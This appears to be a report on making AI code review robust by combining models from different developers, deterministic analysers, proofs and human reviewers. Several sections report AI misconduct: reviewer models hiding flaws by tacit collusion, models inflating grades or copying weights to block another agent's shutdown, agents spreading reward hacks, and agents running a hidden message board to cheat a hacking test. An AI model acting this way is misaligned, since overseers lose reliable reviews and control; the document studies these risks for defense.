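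Conditional cooperation matters when a model would do better to report a flaw even if it were certain that the other would stay silent. Suppose two reviewers each earn 1 if both hide a flaw and 0 if both report it. If only one reports it, that reviewer earns 2 and the other loses 3. An ordinary self-interested model would report the flaw whatever it expected the other to do. But if a model believes there is a probability q that the other's choice will match its own, its expected payoff is 4q − 3 from silence and 2 − 2q from reporting, so it will stay silent if q is above about 83%. A bonus for reporting what the other reviewer hid therefore stops an ordinary self-interested model from staying silent, but may not stop one that expects the other to mirror its choice.

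Honest mistakes by the other reviewers also make it safer for a hostile model to stay silent. In the earlier worked example, a checker misses hard flaws 82% of the time. If a hostile model finds such a flaw and knows the miss rate of the one other reviewer, there is an 82% chance that nobody else will report it. That is above the 75% threshold, so the model does better by staying silent even if the other reviewer is completely honest. With two honest reviewers of this kind, the chance falls to 67%, and the model no longer benefits from silence. Adding a third checker could therefore deter a model from hiding what it finds, even if the extra checker hardly improves the detection of honest mistakes.

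### Experiments with games and prices

A direct test would give models from different developers a reason to hide the same flaw, keep them from communicating, and count how often none of them reported it. The closest experiments use games unrelated to security.

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had several possible answers, and in one version the players tried to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. The score was based on the chance that two randomly chosen players match. If seven of ten players choose one answer, two choose another and one chooses a third, that chance is

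(7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (10 × 9) = 49%

compared with 25% for random choices among four answers.

When players were trying to match, models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models often chose whichever option was central in some way, whereas people relied on cultural associations. Models from the same family matched much more often than a mixed group did, which supports using models from different developers if the concern is tacit coordination. But a single instruction to choose the most culturally relevant answer raised the mixed group's matching rate to human level or above. Differences between models may therefore disappear when they all receive the same prompt, as they often do in a company's review system.

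If Yudkowsky's argument is right, better reasoning should make coordination easier. But in the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B did no better with more reasoning and sometimes did worse. When it reasoned for longer, it often ended up choosing arbitrarily, for example by picking the first answer on a list that the researchers had shuffled. This suggests that extra reasoning alone is not enough, but it is weak evidence about far more capable models, because the experiment tested one fairly small model on questions with nothing at stake.

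Pricing experiments also give the models conflicting interests. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that models told to set prices soon charged more than competitive prices, without being told to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. Concern about starting a price war seems to have contributed to the high prices.

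In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether this still happens when the models come from different developers. Four firms sold similar products for 200 rounds, each using a small, cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The models could not send messages, but each saw all four firms' prices from the last 20 rounds. Each firm earned 0.08 per round if all four charged the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if all four charged 2.05, the price a monopolist would set. A single firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 could earn 0.34, so each had a reason to undercut the others.

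When all four firms used the same model, Claude firms captured 79% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly, Gemini firms 72%, DeepSeek firms 24% and GPT firms none. The GPT firms' prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove customers away, so their lack of extra profit was not a sign of competition.

Mixing two developers' models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of their component models, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market in which each of the four models ran one firm was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found similar levels of collusion whether a pair of models came from one developer or two. In their experiment, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but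 instructing the models not to collude did not.

These results weaken the idea that a second developer's model is enough to break up coordination. They fit the payoff example better, since adding several kinds of model seems to help more than adding just one. Lee's GPT firms also behaved a little like Drexler's defectors, because two of them were enough to keep any market from settling on stable prices.

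The markets gave the models two advantages that a well-designed review would not. Each model could see what the others did and respond over many rounds, so it could learn whether they would keep prices high and punish any that didn't. Reviewers that never see one another's reports can do neither. The researchers also gave the models their aim by telling each one to maximise profit. The experiments show that models with a common interest can pursue it without exchanging messages, but not that defending models have a common interest in hiding flaws.

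### Models that protect or copy other models

A model might also treat another leniently without expecting anything in return. Researchers led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, gave models office tasks that, done properly, would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In one task, the model graded a report on a company that was losing money. The guidelines required a grade of C, which would shut down the agent responsible. In other tasks, the model could switch off the shutdown mechanism or copy the other agent's weights to a different server.

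Some models inflated grades, changed settings or moved the weights. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Song says the instructions never mentioned protecting the other agent. The models learned about the relationship from documents they read while working. Fortune also cites Google DeepMind research suggesting that models in earlier reports resisted their own shutdown largely because prompts stressed the importance of their goal.

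*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed the general pattern. Models protected the other agent more when records described it as a trustworthy colleague. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning increased the protective behaviour in Gemini but reduced it in GPT-5.2.

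The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI agent, which looks more like reluctance to harm a good colleague than loyalty among AIs. That reluctance could still make a cross-check unreliable if a reviewer learned that a rejected patch would count against the model that wrote it.

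The replication describes the other agent by its record and a trust score, not by its developer, so it doesn't show whether a model would favour a competitor's model less than one from its own developer. Either way, a company can avoid the problem by giving the reviewer the code without its author's name or history.

Agents can also misbehave together by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

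An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, all running on the same OpenAI model. Among these agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The agents could see one another's work, so none of this is tacit coordination. But it gives a company a reason to hide one reviewer's conclusions from the next. If the first model's reports show that it approved a dangerous shortcut and that the system accepted the result, the second model may take this as permission to do the same.

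Vaid also found, in support of Drexler, that a model can discourage others from cheating by objecting. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheater when nobody objected, 12 did so after one honest agent posted a warning, and two did so after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated after reading one.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that the system had accepted, while several OpenAI models usually copied the cheat. If a team had included both, the Claude agent would probably have exposed what the others were doing. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Together, the two studies suggest that models from different developers can behave very differently, but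 that a defender can't tell from the developer's name which model will report a cheat.

### The OpenAI agents' message board

The largest known case of AI agents acting together in secret is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on an internal test of hacking skills. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, thousands of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. After finding the answers, they kept working together to understand the system that would score them and might catch them cheating.

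According to Anderson, the agents had broken into an internal package manager, a store of software components, and ran the board by writing messages in file names. Some reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing it. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents set it up again.

These agents communicated openly and all came from one developer, so the case offers very little evidence about whether they could have coordinated without messages, and no evidence about whether a competitor's model would have joined them. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more willing to defer to the group. Models from a developer that trains differently might be less willing, although Anthropic's agents also shared instructions and accounts in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

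The incident counts more heavily against the idea that collusion becomes fragile as more agents take part. Thousands of agents had a chance to report the others, and Anderson knows of no evidence that any did. The payoff example predicts this result when a shared disposition determines every agent's choice. But Anderson suggests that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents most likely to object may never have seen it.

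Anderson recommends that the models monitoring a group of agents come from a different family than the agents. Something in a shared environment that leads one copy of a model to misbehave may well lead other copies to do the same, including a copy assigned to report misbehavior. Another developer's model could respond differently to the same messages. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident includes no example of any model watching the agents and deciding whether to report them.

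## Checks of a different kind: program analysers, proofs and human reviewers

Models that read code can overlook the same flaw, and hostile models could all leave it out of their reports. A deterministic check, which applies fixed rules instead of a trained model's judgement, largely avoids both problems for the flaws it covers. Ghanem therefore prefers such checks to a second model wherever they exist. He thinks their weakness is that they cover too little.

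### How the tools work

A static analyser examines a program without running it. One common method is to trace data from places where outsiders can enter it, such as a web form, to places where it could do harm, such as a database command. The analyser reports any route on which the program doesn't make the data safe first.

A memory sanitiser checks a program while it runs. The compiler adds a check to each memory access, and the program stops if, for example, it writes the eleventh character of a name into space reserved for ten. Without the sanitiser, the program might keep running after the error.

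A fuzzer runs a program thousands or millions of times on altered inputs, keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code, alters those further and records any crash. Engineers often run a fuzzer and a sanitiser together, because a sanitiser can catch only the errors that some input triggers.

A proof checker can cover every input. A person or, now often, an AI model writes a proof that a program satisfies its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. The checker confirms that each step follows by the rules of logic. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small and simple.

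A language model may miss a buffer overflow because the code looks like thousands of harmless examples. That resemblance doesn't affect a sanitiser, which tests only whether the write stayed inside its buffer. A model can also find bugs that a fuzzer may miss. If a program misbehaves only when a file begins with one particular four-byte number, a fuzzer that guesses at random has one chance in 4.3 billion of finding it on each try, while a model that reads the code can see the number there.

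Ghanem's claim that these tools supply exactly the independence that a set of similar models lacks is slightly too strong for fuzzers. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning applies to any two checkers. For example, an error that appears only after a rare sequence of five requests may be hard for a model to work out and for a fuzzer to trigger.

Models can also improve the tools. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model wrote new test programs for zlib, a widely used compression library. The existing fuzzing set-up fed random data to one group of functions. The model's most successful test program found bugs in states that arise only when the operating system cannot accept data fast enough. A hostile model could write test programs that steer the fuzzer away from a flaw, so a defender should check which parts of the code the fuzzer reached.

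A model will not necessarily use a tool it has access to. Cloudflare connected the static analyser Semgrep to its flaw-searching agents, but in a month they never ran it, and read and ran the code instead. An organisation that wants an analyser's results should run the analyser as a separate step.

### What fixed rules cannot see

Suppose a customer of an online shop is viewing invoice 1041 and can see a stranger's invoice by changing the number in the web address to 1042. The program doesn't crash or misuse memory. Its only fault is that it breaks the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, and no tool can test that rule until someone writes it down. The same goes for business rules, such as a limit on refunds. Ghanem adds that fuzzers find crashes but miss silent leaks.

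A language model may well notice the problem with the invoices, because it has read about many similar mistakes. Another developer's model is more useful to add than another sanitiser for flaws of this kind.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known program to be proved correct is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. The proof also rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows and memory leaks, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the original proof took about 20 person-years. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof has about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code.

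Even so, the proofs rest on assumptions, which seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a sound initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory.

The proof that secrets do not leak also does not cover timing channels, which let an attacker learn a secret from how long an operation takes. On some processors, automatic tools also check the compiler's output, so the proofs no longer depend on the compiler.

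seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical bug in one of these gaps. A program with enough authority could crash the whole system through an operation on the processor's cache. The bug affected all previous versions on some 32-bit Arm set-ups, including ones with proofs, which did not rule it out because they assume that cache operations are correct. For the next release, developers audited code that the proofs do not cover. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues they fixed.

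Reviewers can therefore use a proof to decide where to look. Two models that search seL4's proved C code for buffer overflows will probably find none. They could be more useful checking the roughly 1,500 lines of assembly and start-up code that the proof does not cover.

### Proofs written by AI models

Few organisations can devote 20 person-years to a proof, but models are greatly reducing the work required. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. It proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems, while the best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340. The researchers kept the test theorems out of the training data, but the model had learned from other seL4 proofs and received the relevant definitions. It also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security projects.

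Larger models have improved quickly on DafnyBench, a test in which they restore missing hints so that an automatic verifier will accept a program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model in the original study succeeded on about 68% of programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the best model had reached 89.2%, and that 96.8% of programs were solved by at least one of the models tested.

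Using several models works especially well for proofs because a proof checker rejects bad ones. The organisation can accept whichever proof passes, without the false alarms that a second reviewer brings. On DafnyBench, combining the models cut failures from 10.8% to 3.2%. Combining the models helped far less on 4,006 harder tasks in the proof language Lean, probably because the second-best model solved only 12.7% of them. GPT-5 alone solved 38.0%, and all the models together solved 41.8%. Neither comparison shows how much the best model alone would have gained from more attempts.

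Companies have begun to apply AI-written proofs to real software. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026), AI provers from two companies wrote proofs about cryptographic code already in production, and Lean checked every proof. The pipeline first translates the code into Lean, so if the translation is wrong, a correct proof could still be misleading.

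Lean-zip, a version of zlib, is an example of a larger program with such proofs. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote much of the code and proofs in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One theorem states that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original exactly.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the lean-zip library with fuzzers and sanitisers, after the theorems were removed so that the agent would not know about them. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found two bugs outside the proofs. One was an overflow in the runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on. The other let a 156-byte file crash lean-zip's archive reader, for which nobody had written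 proofs.

A proof also guarantees only what its specification states. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem about lean-zip. Lean-zip does compress data, and it passed a test suite, according to Lean (2026), but the example shows why someone has to check that a theorem captures what users want.

That check is weaker if one model writes everything. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, two Claude models generated the theorem statements, the main definitions and the proofs for a cryptographic protocol, under human supervision. If the models had misread the protocol, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. Another developer's model would be useful for comparing the statements with the paper that describes the protocol.

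A hostile model gains nothing by writing a false proof unless it can exploit an error in the checking software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that such errors exist. By Lean's logical definition, a function that extracts part of a text returned nothing when given an impossibly distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

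The trick worked only because the proof used an option that trusts compiled code, so Lean's core checker was not at fault. Lean lists that extra assumption when a user asks what a proof depends on, and an organisation can refuse proofs that rely on it. The organisation can also run each proof through several checkers, because independent ones exist in C++, Rust and Lean itself. This is a form of N-version programming, and it suits this task because a false proof would have to get past every checker, while wrongly rejecting a sound one wastes only time.

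### Human reviewers

People have to decide what a program should do, but they can also look for ordinary flaws. Their mistakes may differ from a model's because people learn differently. Ghanem cites evidence that altered images which reliably fool AI classifiers affect people only when people have very little time to look. He still thinks organisations should measure how independent their reviewers are.

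A reviewer can easily lose that independence. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem explains that they read the assistant's output and adopted the assumptions in it. The study is only indirect evidence about review, because the participants were writing code, and the assistant was far weaker than today's models.

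Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways to make people think for themselves when using AI advice. They asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some people had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. These groups relied on bad advice less than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so reviewers may resist such rules.

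Suppose a model misses 10% of flaws, a person working alone misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 2%. Now suppose the person sees the model's verdicts first and accepts half of the "safe" ones without checking the code properly. The person then misses 60% of the flaws that the model missed, and the joint miss rate rises to 6%.

Ghanem suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, and recommends adding known flaws to the material they review. He cites research on automation that found that both experts and novices stop checking a system that is usually right, and that training does little to prevent this. Their vigilance returned when the system's reliability varied. A reviewer who never overrules a model with a known error rate is probably not checking its output.

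Ghanem also predicts that people will catch more errors if they carefully examine a sample of actions than if they have to approve every one. He would abandon this prediction if reviewers kept catching the same share of errors as their workload grew.

### Measuring whether a second model is worth adding

Ghanem's protocol starts with three kinds of test case: code with flaws made by the model that wrote it (the builder), code with planted flaws, and sound code. The organisation then calculates the coincident-failure ratio separately for each class of flaw, because a reviewer's failures might be independent of the builder's on memory errors but coincide with them on access rules.

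Small numbers make the results hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewing model misses 20 of 200 planted flaws and 60 of 200 flaws that the builder made. The ratio of the miss rates is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 4.8. If the organisation divides these flaws evenly among ten classes, each class has 20 flaws of each kind. A class in which the reviewer misses two planted flaws and six of the builder's also has a ratio of 3, but the interval runs from about 0.7 to 13. In that class, the reviewer could be independent of the builder or share nearly all its blind spots. It therefore makes sense to test a few important classes thoroughly.

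To decide whether to buy a second model, the organisation also has to compare it with a second run of the first. Suppose the first model misses 40 planted flaws. A second run catches 10 of them and another developer's model catches 16, including eight that both catch. Of the ten flaws that only one of the two options catches, the other developer's model catches eight. This is weak evidence that it is the better option, because a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time if the two were equally good.

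Planted flaws can show only how well a model finds similar flaws. Cloudflare doesn't state a miss rate for its own system because nobody has a list of every real bug in its code. Past vulnerabilities are more realistic than planted ones, but models may have read about them in training.

Cloudflare warns that suppliers can change settings, such as a model's effort level, within a single version. Repeating the measurements regularly, and not only after model updates, would catch these changes. The organisation should also keep the test cases secret and replace them from time to time, because an attacker who knew them could prepare a model to pass.

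The protocol would test two of Ghanem's hypotheses about models. He expects the ratio to exceed 1 when builder and reviewer have the same origins, especially for flaws in what the code means rather than how it is written. A ratio indistinguishable from 1 in every class would refute this expectation.

He also expects the developer's name to predict the ratio less well than the overlap in the models' training data, lineage and training procedures. He would consider this refuted if the developer's name alone explained most of the variation in the ratio across pairs of models. Kim and colleagues' results from exam questions favour his view, since choosing another company's model reduced matching errors only modestly. But outsiders will struggle to test the full hypothesis while developers keep their training data secret.

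As of July 2026, nobody had run the protocol with models as builder, defender and tester together.

### What a fixed budget buys

The table gives a rough comparison based on the earlier worked example, in which one model misses 10% of flaws. It assumes that another developer's model is equally good and shares half of the first model's hard flaws, and that the tool's and the person's misses are independent of the model's.

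| Added to one run of a model | Flaws still missed | Best against |
|---|---|---|
| A second run of the same model | 6.8% | Misses that vary from run to run |
| A model from another developer | 3.6% | One model's habits, or sabotage of one developer |
| A tool that catches 40% of all flaws | 6.0% | Memory errors and other breaches of a written rule |
| A person who misses 20% and reads everything | 2.0% | Wrong specifications and access rules |

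A second run of the same model is the easiest to buy because it needs no new contract or software. Cloudflare reports that each extra pass costs about half as much as the initial search, so a full search by another developer's model may cost as much as two extra passes. In the example, three full runs of one model miss 5.5% of flaws. Even if extra passes work as well as full runs, the other developer's model is the better purchase if less than about 80% of the flaws that are hard for the first model to find are also hard for the second. The second model must also be about as good as the first, and in XBOW's test Gemini did slightly worse than a second run of Sonnet.

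A deterministic tool has to catch 32% of all flaws to match the second run, and 64% to match the other developer's model. That may be realistic for an image decoder written in C, where many serious flaws are memory errors, but it is unlikely for a website that handles insurance claims. Even there, the tool may be worth having for the flaws it covers, because attackers can't count on it to have the same blind spots as a model. It is also the best protection when the models all fail to report the same flaw, provided someone else has written the rule it applies.

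The human reviewer has the lowest miss rate in the table but takes a great deal of time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes contain a flaw, and the first model misses one. A person who spends half an hour on each change will work for 500 hours and have an 80% chance of catching that flaw. That averages 625 hours for each additional flaw caught, compared with about 37 hours of human time when the second check is the other developer's model.

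Organisations should therefore save human time for work that models and tools do badly, such as writing specifications, deciding who may see what, and settling disagreements between models. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models are probably weakest on software unlike their training data, such as industrial control systems and medical devices, so experts in those fields may be worth their cost.

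People also have to fix what the models find. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the disclosures may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. Still, an organisation with a backlog like this would gain more from another engineer to fix vulnerabilities than from another model to find them.

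A much weaker second model can create more work than its extra findings justify. Suppose it misses 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 20% of clean changes. Over the same 1,000 changes, it has only a 30% chance of catching the one flaw the first model missed, and it adds 188 false alarms. If each takes half an hour to check, that is more than 300 hours per additional flaw found. Trail of Bits has seen that weaker models tend to report crashes that could never happen in real use, which is one cause of such false alarms. Letting the weak model veto the first model's reports would be worse still, because it would throw out about six of the nine real flaws the first model found.

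The calculation changes if the defender is worried about one developer in particular. If the defender runs a weaker open model on its own computers, the supplier can't change the answers later. But as Rescorla points out, the model may still behave maliciously if the defender can't trust whoever trained it. For a few critical systems, it may be worth spending 300 hours per flaw to have a reviewer that the main supplier does not control.
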